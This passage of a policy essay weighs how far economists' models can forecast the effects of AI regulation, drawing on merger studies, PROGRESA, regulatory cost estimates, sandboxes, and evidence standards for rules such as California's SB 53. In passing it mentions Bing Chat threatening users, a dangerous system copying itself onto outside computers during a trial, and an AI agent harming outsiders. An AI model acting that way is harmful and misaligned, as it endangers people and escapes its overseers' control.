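A model tailored to its industry can also do better than a standard one. *Simulating a Homogenous Product Merger* examines the oil company Tesoro's purchase of a Los Angeles refinery in 2013, which had little or no effect on petrol prices. The data ruled out the standard model's prediction, but did not rule out the prediction of a model in which a few large refiners compete alongside small ones that accept the market price. The tailored model also gave more believable profit margins, which a regulator could have checked before the merger.

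For lawmakers, a tax is a closer parallel to regulation than a merger is. Weinberg and Hosken describe a study by Rojas (2008) of a large increase in the American tax on beer. Models in which brewers compete predicted the resulting prices well, while models in which they collude did not. A tax raises every brewer's costs by a known amount, so economists have less to guess.

Studies of two or three mergers can't show whether merger simulation is useful on average. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with outcomes for 101 mergers in packaged consumer goods. The simulations typically predicted larger price rises than occurred. But they were better than simpler methods, including rules of thumb based on market concentration, at identifying the mergers that led to large price changes. So a simulation can help a regulator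 decide which merger to investigate first, even if it is poor at predicting how much prices will rise.

However, all 101 mergers went ahead. Authorities will have blocked some of the mergers that looked most dangerous, and nobody can check the forecasts for those. The same is true of AI rules that legislatures reject because a model predicted they would backfire.

### School subsidies in Mexico

One of the best-known successes comes from PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that Mexico began in 1997. It paid poor rural families if their children attended at least 85% of school days. The payments and other cash aid came to about $55 a month, or roughly a quarter of an average family's income. To measure the effect, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a comparison group.

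Todd and Wolpin used the experiment to test a model of how parents decide about school, work and having children. They fitted the model only to families who had received no subsidy, meaning those in the comparison villages and those in the other villages before payments began. Then they predicted the subsidy's effect and compared the prediction with the experimental result.

Their model could predict the effect of a payment that none of these families had received because the families had already faced a similar choice. A child at school can't earn a full wage. Suppose a child could earn 300 pesos a month, and the programme pays 100 pesos for attending school. School now costs the family 200 pesos in lost income instead of 300, the same as in a village where children earn 200. The family is also 100 pesos better off than a family in that other village, whether the child works or studies.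 In symbols:

subsidy of 100 = wage lower by 100 + extra income of 100

Comparing villages with different child wages shows the effect of the first part, and comparing richer and poorer families shows the effect of the second (author's own illustration of the method). In the full model, parents also look ahead and decide whether to have another child.

Todd and Wolpin report that the predictions were close to the experimental results. They then used the model to study untried programmes, such as doubling the payments or giving a bonus only for finishing junior secondary school. They found a payment schedule that would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment alone could not have identified this schedule, because it tested only the one the government chose.

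The test was fair but not blind. Todd and Wolpin could have seen the experiment's results while they were building the model, because its last survey was in November 1999, more than two years before the first version of the paper. Leaving the subsidised families out of the fitting reduced this risk, but they could still have dropped versions of the model that predicted badly. They also had to assume that comparison families didn't expect to join the programme later. To check this, they tested the model against behaviour in both years and found that it fitted as well in 1998, when rumours could have spread, as in 1997.

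Other forecasts of how people respond to payments have done less well. According to Todd and Wolpin's later survey, estimates from non-experimental data predicted that taxes would change people's working hours somewhat more than they did in American income-guarantee experiments of the 1970s. The experiments also had problems, though, and researchers didn't assume their results were right.

### What new rules cost

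Regulators also forecast what a rule will cost, and firms often cite such figures when they oppose a rule. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety, with later assessments of their costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

For rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. They therefore don't support the conclusion that regulation is cheaper than people fear. Forecasts of total cost were often wrong because the rules led to less change than expected. Some firms didn't comply, and some were already cleaner than the regulator thought.

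For example, a regulator might expect 100 factories to fit a filter costing $1 million each, for a total of $100 million. If only 60 do so, the total is $60 million. The forecast is 67% too high even though the price per filter was right, and the public gets only 60% of the expected benefit. Low costs can therefore mean that a rule is failing. In New York, few employers have paid for audits under the hiring law, which makes the law look cheap.

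Forecasts of unit cost were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits to pollute. Harrington and colleagues suggest that firms found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen. A rule that lets firms choose how to comply gives them more room to find such methods. The backfiring model leaves out this kind of invention because its costs, *c*₀ and *c*₁, are fixed.

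### Which of these advantages AI forecasts have

The better forecasts started from a large amount of relevant data. Todd and Wolpin had surveys of about 24,000 households, and merger economists usually have detailed sales records. Laufer and colleagues had no such data, and changing only the developer's cost of safety work in their simplest example shows how much that matters (author's own calculations):

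| Developer's cost of safety work (*c*₀) | Safety with no rule | Downstream floors that backfire | Effect of a downstream floor of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 | None |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 to 0.50 | Safety falls to 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.31 to 0.375 | Safety rises to 0.45 |

The three ranges don't overlap. A lawmaker who misjudges the cost by a factor of two could reject a floor that would have helped. The merger forecasts often missed by a wide margin even with good sales data, so AI forecasts made without any data probably deserve less trust.

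The forecast for the Mexican programme succeeded even though the programme was entirely new and worth a quarter of a family's income, because differences in child wages had already exposed families to something like the subsidy. In AI, the best substitute for those wage differences may be customers' demands. Some banks and hospitals probably require a certain level of safety in their contracts with software suppliers, which is a private version of a safety floor. Researchers could check whether developers do less safety work on models that they adapt for those suppliers. This check wouldn't work for a developer that sells everyone the same model, because it can't do less work for one customer.

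Forecasters also need to know how people can respond to the rule. Mexican parents could send a child to school or not, and surveys recorded what they did. An AI developer facing a new rule can cut its safety work, renegotiate its contracts, avoid tests, or withdraw a product. A model that includes only one of these responses may predict that response correctly and still get the outcome wrong. Similarly, the airline forecasts were wrong about the airlines' conduct even though they were right about the change of ownership.

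The accuracy of a prediction also depends on how many families or firms it covers. If a model makes random errors about individual families, those errors partly cancel out across thousands of families, but they may not across five or six frontier developers. One chief executive who cares unusually strongly about safety, or about winning, could change the result for the whole industry. Forecasts should be more reliable for rules on downstream firms, because there are far more of these firms.

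### Testing a prediction before there is a law

Researchers can test some parts of a prediction before a legislature acts. A laboratory experiment with paid participants is the most direct way to find out whether people respond to incentives as a model assumes. The race experiment mentioned earlier is one example, and its result supports one assumption of the race models.

A similar experiment could test the backfiring prediction. Participants would play in pairs, one as the developer and one as the downstream firm, and earn real money according to the profit formulas. The researcher would randomly assign some pairs a safety floor of 0.38 and others no floor. The model predicts an average safety level of 0.38 with the floor and 0.50 without it. Other pairs would split profit after the downstream firm's safety costs, instead of splitting revenue. A weak floor should have no effect on these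 pairs, so the experiment would also test whether the way the developer is paid matters as much as the model predicts.

The prediction could easily fail because the partner may refuse the deal. With a floor of 0.49, a developer that does nothing earns 0.245 and leaves its partner 0.005. People in bargaining experiments often refuse offers this unequal, even though refusing costs them money. If the partner refuses, both earn nothing. The developer earns 0.1875 by doing its usual work, so doing nothing is better for the developer only if the chance that its partner accepts is above 0.1875 ÷ 0.245, or 77%. With a floor of 0.38, doing nothing earns the developer only 0.190, so the chance has to be above 99% (author's own calculation). The floors that reduce safety most in the model are therefore also those where the developer gains least by cutting back, and a slight risk of refusal would be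 enough to stop it.

A company is probably less likely than a student to give up a small profit out of anger, so an experiment might make backfiring look rarer than it would be in a real market. The researcher also chooses the costs and revenues. An experiment can therefore test how people respond to given incentives, but it would take contracts and accounts to show whether real AI firms face those incentives.

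Computer simulations are cheaper still. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues first solved their model of the media's influence on developers for infinitely large populations, then checked it with simulated populations of limited size, repeating each simulation 100 times. A simulated developer compares its earnings with another's and is more likely to copy a developer that earns more. With their settings, a developer that sees another earning one unit more copies it 73% of the time (author's calculation from their formula). The simulations are a useful check on the mathematics, but they provide no evidence that real developers copy one another, because the programmers wrote the copying rule into them.

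Researchers have also begun to replace such simple rules with language models, which read a description of the situation and choose what to do. Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?*, had language models play developers, regulators and users of AI. The language models' choices showed less trust and less cooperation than those of the players in the standard mathematical version, and the results depended partly on the language model used. If two language models make different choices in the same developer role, at least one of them, and possibly both, is a poor stand-in for a real developer.

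Even if language models behave as an incentive model predicts, the result is hard to interpret. Their training text includes papers on game theory, so a language model that free-rides may be repeating what economists expect. A better test would have language models predict the effect of a real rule before the results are known. For example, researchers could ask them now how many New York employers will post audits once the city enforces its hiring law more strictly, and compare the answers with the count a year later. Until language models have a record of such predictions, they are more useful for finding loopholes. If a language model playing a developer finds a way round a draft rule, lawyers can check whether the wording allows it, even if the language model doesn't reason like a company.

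In a *regulatory sandbox*, firms try out real products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The EU's AI Act provides for such sandboxes. Regulators can use them to learn whether a required test is technically possible, how long it takes, and whether two inspectors agree on how safe the same product is. The results can also replace some of the guesses in an incentive model. If ten firms each spend between $1 million and $3 million on a required test, the modeller has a realistic range for its cost. The true range may be higher, because firms that volunteer are likely to be well prepared.

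A sandbox is much less useful for finding out whether firms will obey a rule, because the firms have volunteered and know that the regulator is watching. Under the AI Act, a firm that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act while it is in the sandbox. This protection encourages firms to join and be open about problems, but it also removes the fines whose effect lawmakers would want to measure. A developer that planned to leave safety work to its customers would have little reason to do so while the regulator was watching, and could start when the trial ended.

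## Choosing a rule when the models are untested

Experiments and sandboxes can check parts of a prediction, but legislators often have to vote before anyone has run one. In that case, they have to decide how much evidence to demand and whether to act now or wait for more.

### How much evidence a rule needs

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, who later co-wrote the California report behind SB 53, published the essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* with 16 co-authors. In a passage that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes, they argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" measures. They want researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing technology. For example, a chatbot that explains how to make a poison poses little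 marginal risk if any search engine would have done the same.

Supporters of this approach also want policy to help produce evidence faster. For instance, a legislature could protect outside researchers who try to break a model's safeguards in good faith, since developers' terms of service often forbid such tests.

People also disagree about what counts as evidence. In health policy, evidence usually means trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also accept forecasts from theory. An untested incentive model would therefore count as some evidence by the standard used in economic policy, but as none by the usual standard in health policy.

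*Pitfalls*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, objects that the evidence about AI is itself biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a language model that insults an ethnic group, but not one that describes its members in subtly worse terms.

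A good safety record can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues point out that nine successful launches preceded the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Even if every launch had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39% (author's own calculation).

They also warn that industries use demands for evidence to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. They compare these with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill on similar grounds. They also complain that the evidence-based essay did not list the industry ties of five of its authors. A note was later added to the essay acknowledging that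 several authors had unlisted affiliations, without identifying those affiliations.

The historical comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is weaker than it looks. An honest scientist would use much the same words about a claim that was poorly supported, so the wording is weak evidence of motive. These cases are also famous because the dangers turned out to be real. To know how often "wait for more evidence" is bad advice, one would also have to count the alarms that turned out to be false.

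But the point about biased evidence holds regardless of anyone's motives. A government may wait a long time for developers to release evidence against their own products.

Casper and colleagues propose different standards for different rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, while *process* rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring records. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Simple arithmetic supports much of this. A rule is worth adopting when:

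chance that the danger is real × harm × share of the harm the rule prevents > cost of the rule

Suppose a danger would cause $1 billion of harm if it were real. A reporting duty that costs $5 million and prevents 10% of the harm is worthwhile if the danger has more than a 5% chance of being real. A ban that costs $300 million and prevents half of the harm is worthwhile only if that chance is above 60% (author's own calculation). Bommasani and his co-authors reserve their high standard for highly committal policies, so the two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest.

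Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers. Most require only documents. One would let courts compare a defendant's safety records with those of similar developers, which would put a developer with unusually thin records at a disadvantage. None of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed in February 2025 had adopted that measure.

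They reply to critics who call the list a burden that leading developers have already promised to carry out some of its most demanding items. Other critics fear that the list will lead to stricter rules, but they reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. Both replies are reasonable, but process rules can have hidden drawbacks. For example, a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing, so a legislature should check how developers would respond to each measure before assuming that it will produce evidence.

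### The case against early rules

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. Casper and colleagues quote him as one of several sceptics. Two common reasons for delaying regulation are that early rules protect large companies from competition and lock in mistakes.

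The first argument is that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a law costs every developer $2 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for a start-up that earns $10 million. But a legislature can exempt small companies. SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million of revenue, where $2 million would be 0.4% (author's own calculation). This exemption also means that a small developer with a dangerous model escapes those duties.

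The prospect of a rule can also discourage innovation. The economist Joshua Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% once an extension of product liability became possible. This is a large effect, but we can't tell from patent counts whether the missing inventions would have done more good than harm.

The short history of AI law gives less support to the fear of locking in mistakes. Colorado replaced its AI Act before the main duties applied, the EU postponed many of its own, and California began work on revising SB 53 within a year. Technology may be harder to change than law. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactors and the industry then kept using those designs. If AI develops in the same way and a government waits for proof of harm, developers may no longer be able to switch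 easily to a safer design.

One compromise is to agree now on what evidence would trigger a rule. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, recommends *if-then commitments* of the form "if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y". For example, a developer might have to protect a model's files from theft if the model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons. People who expect the danger and people who don't can both agree to this, because the safeguard costs developers little if the danger never appears.

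An if-then commitment also helps show whether a call for more evidence is sincere, because someone who honestly wants more evidence should be able to say which evidence would be enough. But the "if" usually depends on a test that the developer runs and may prefer to avoid. Transformer's article favours requiring developers to write and keep such commitments while leaving the details to them. That avoids writing the wrong test into law, but it lets developers choose triggers they don't expect to reach.

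### Deploying, waiting or running a trial

Society forgoes the benefits of AI while it waits for evidence, so whether waiting makes sense depends on what society learns in that time. Suppose a new AI system gives society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 20% chance of being dangerous and causing an irreversible loss of 100. Deploying it now has a total benefit of 20 and an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the expected net benefit is 0.

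If waiting one period reveals whether the system is dangerous, society gives up the first period's gain of 10 but can then avoid deploying the system if it is dangerous. Society has an 80% chance of gaining 10 in the second period, so waiting is worth 8.

The government could also allow a trial at one-tenth scale in the first period. The trial brings a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If it reveals the danger, the second period is again worth 8, for a total of 1 − 2 + 8 = 7.

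Now suppose that the danger can be discovered only through use. The government then learns nothing by waiting. Deploying in the second period would bring a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 20, so the government would never deploy, and waiting is worth 0.

| Choice | Value if waiting reveals the danger | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0 | 0 |
| Wait one period | 8 | 0 |
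| Trial at one-tenth scale | 7 | 7 |

A government that doesn't know which column applies should choose the trial unless it is at least 87.5% sure that waiting would reveal the danger. If the chance of danger is below about 11%, deploying now is best in both columns. If only use reveals the danger, the trial is best for any chance between about 11% and 55%, so the government wouldn't need a precise estimate (author's own calculations).

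The case for the trial depends on two assumptions, both doubtful for the catastrophes that frontier laws target. The first is that a small trial can do only a small amount of damage. If a dangerous system could cause the full loss of 100 during the trial, for example by copying itself onto outside computers, the trial would be worth 1 − 20 + 8 = −11. The second is that the trial always exposes the danger. If the trial sometimes missed it and the government then deployed the system fully, the trial would have to detect the danger at least 56% of the time to be worth running (author's own calculations).

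### What economists assume about learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns by waiting. In its model, many industries decide when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. At some point a disaster may reveal that the new technology is harmful, and some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 10 years without a disaster, the chance falls to 13%, and after 20 years to 8% (author's own calculation).

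An industry should switch when:

yearly gain from switching > chance of a disaster that year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if it can't

The least harmful industries therefore switch first, and the others follow as fears fade. In the example, where the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm grows with the technology's abilities. If the harm is smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

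Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly, because part of the harm falls on other people. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a different tax for each industry could correct this, but the right tax is very sensitive to the numbers assumed. With the starting values in their example, if misuse in an industry would cost outsiders as much each year as the industry produces, the tax should be 36% of the industry's output if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and 250% if it improves by 3.8% (author's own calculation). No forecaster can reliably tell these two rates apart. A cruder policy, a "regulatory sandbox", bars the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a set date and lets the rest decide for themselves. In their model, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation, but the regulator still has to know which industries are the most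 dangerous.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about learning. In his main model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but causes harm of 50 in each period if it is dangerous, and society can stop using it at any time. Without learning, using AI is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 20%. If full use in the first period reveals any danger, the limit rises to 33%, because society can stop after one bad period and otherwise continue safely (author's own derivation). The formula in the January 2024 manuscript would give 50%, but it has a sign error.

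If society can't stop using AI once it has started, a government that expects AI to do more good than harm should adopt it more slowly, in case use reveals a danger. In the same situation, a government that expects more harm than good may want to allow a little use that it would otherwise have banned, to learn from it.

The better assumption depends on the danger. Gans considers laboratory testing suitable for products such as drugs and building materials, but less so for AI that changes how people behave. Laboratory tests can show whether a model gives advice on weapons, but not how ten years of AI tutoring would affect students' motivation. The line between testing and use isn't always clear, though. The Medicare breach showed that laboratory work on an AI agent with internet access can harm outsiders before any customer has used the agent.

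*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for a general audience, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. Someone also has to decide when such experiments are necessary, and developers may be too optimistic to choose well.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) initially found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough. When tests were cheap, they recommended combining mandatory tests with liability for harm. In a 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues emphasise that developers may underestimate the risks and that regulators can't observe what developers believe. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer 10, and society thinks there is a 20% chance that the model will do 100 of harm. Society then expects a net loss of 10. But a developer that puts the chance at 5% expects to pay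 only 5 in liability, so it releases the model (author's own calculation). Taxes on harm fail for the same reason.

Guerreiro and colleagues now recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the model fully or must test it on a limited number of users, then uses what it learns to approve or withdraw the model. This achieves the best outcome in their model without requiring the regulator to know what developers believe. However, they define the best outcome by society's estimate of the risk, so the policy works well only if that estimate is accurate. They cite a case from April 2026, when Anthropic voluntarily limited access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about possible risks before a wider release.

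A limited test might also reveal little. In their model, the chance that a test produces useful information is:

(number of users tested ÷ number needed for certainty)^*α*

A lower *α* makes small tests more informative. If *α* is 0.5 and only a full release would be certain to produce information, a test on a tenth of the population has a 32% chance of producing any (author's own calculation). That would be too low to justify the trial in the earlier example.

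In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator that doesn't know how learning works at all. They find that the policy with the best worst-case result combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments. This suits a government that can't choose between the assumptions of Acemoglu and Lensman and those of Gans. But preparing for the worst case can sacrifice a lot if that case is unlikely.

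### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

These models treat a rule as a final decision, but passing one rule can make the next more or less likely. Supporters of a weak rule often hope it will lead to a stronger one, while critics fear it will satisfy the public and end demand for stronger rules. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists, calls this loss of demand "regulation fatigue". The post supports weak rules mainly as a step towards a ban on superintelligent AI that would last until developers can prove it is safe.

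There is little evidence either way. The most rigorous study found for the post is a 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues of the *foot-in-the-door effect*, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect. Such research is also a poor guide to a legislature, where lobbyists and elections affect the outcome.

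In California, stronger auditor laws and proposed safety standards followed SB 53, a weak law. SB 53 appears to have led to them, but the summer's hacks may have prompted some of those steps, and a state willing to pass the first law was probably more willing than most to pass others. Colorado instead replaced a demanding law with a milder one.

A lawmaker can at least work out how much fatigue would make a weak rule worse than no rule. Suppose a weak rule prevents 10% of the harm from AI and a strong one would prevent 50%. Without the weak rule, the legislature has a 30% chance of passing the strong one, so the expected reduction in harm is 15%. With the weak rule in place, the reduction is 10%, and replacing it with the strong rule would add 40 percentage points. The weak rule is worth having unless it lowers the chance of passing the strong one from 30% to below 12.5%. If the weak rule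 prevented only 2% of the harm, lowering that chance to 27% would make it worse than no rule (author's own calculation).

A weak rule has an advantage if it produces information, because reports from whistleblowers or inspectors can create demand for a stronger rule. A weak federal law that overrides state laws carries a greater risk than fatigue, because it could stop states from passing stronger rules even if their voters wanted them.

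### A procedure for policymakers

A policymaker can use untested models without trusting any one of them. The following steps make the guesses explicit and easier to correct:

1. List the firms that the rule binds, and everyone else who can respond to it.
2. Write down how each of them would probably respond, and why.
3. Change the doubtful assumptions one at a time and see which predictions survive.
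4. Prefer a version of the rule whose benefit is a robust prediction.
5. Record the prediction before the rule takes effect, along with the data that would refute it.
6. Phase the rule in, or set a date to review it.

SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. This duty is a good one to try incentive models on, because other states may adopt it. The developers' lawyers can respond by rewriting the frameworks, customers and insurers can compare them, and rival developers can copy the weakest.

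The forum post on weak rules predicts that a duty like this might lead developers to publish "toothless frameworks". Suppose a developer is considering a promise to have outsiders test every model before release. The promise would win it $3 million of business, but it has a 20% chance of breaking the promise to meet a launch date. If a breach costs only SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost is $0.2 million, so the developer makes the promise. If a breach also leads to lawsuits that cost $20 million, the expected cost is $4.2 million, so the developer leaves the promise out (author's own calculation). Raising the penalty for broken promises can therefore reduce the number of promises.

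This prediction depends on the assumptions. If customers compare frameworks carefully, the promise might win $6 million in business, and the developer would make it despite the risk of lawsuits. If nobody checks compliance, the developer might make the promise and break it. So the policymaker can't be confident about whether frameworks will become stronger or weaker.

Even with all these changes, publication still lets outsiders see what each developer has promised and when it weakens the wording, provided someone keeps the old versions. New York's experience with erased hiring audits suggests that the state should keep them itself. A short list of minimum commitments, such as outside testing before release, would also stop developers from removing everything of substance from their frameworks. Such a minimum requirement on developers doesn't make AI less safe in either supply-chain model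 if the state enforces it and developers stay in the market. The policymaker would therefore keep the duty to publish and add a few minimum commitments that officials can check.

The next step is to record a prediction that could turn out wrong. For the duty without minimum commitments, the prediction might be that by January 2028 the average framework will contain at least a quarter fewer checkable promises than in June 2025, before the legislature added disclosure duties to the bill. Developers might also weaken their promises because of competition, so the evaluator should count the promises that the same companies make on subjects outside the law, such as labelling AI-made images. Those promises provide a comparison group even though every large developer is subject to the law. If only the promises in the frameworks become rarer, the law is the more likely cause.

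A review date is usually better than an expiry date. Suppose a testing laboratory costs a developer $10 million and saves it $4 million a year in compliance costs. The laboratory pays for itself after two and a half years, so a developer that expected the rule to expire after two years wouldn't build it (author's own calculation). With a review date, the rule stays in force unless the legislature changes it.

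The legislature could also add an if-then clause that brings the minimum commitments into effect automatically if the number of checkable promises falls by a quarter. Developers might pad their frameworks with easy promises to avoid triggering the clause, so the state should publish its definition of a checkable promise in advance and have someone independent of the developers count them.
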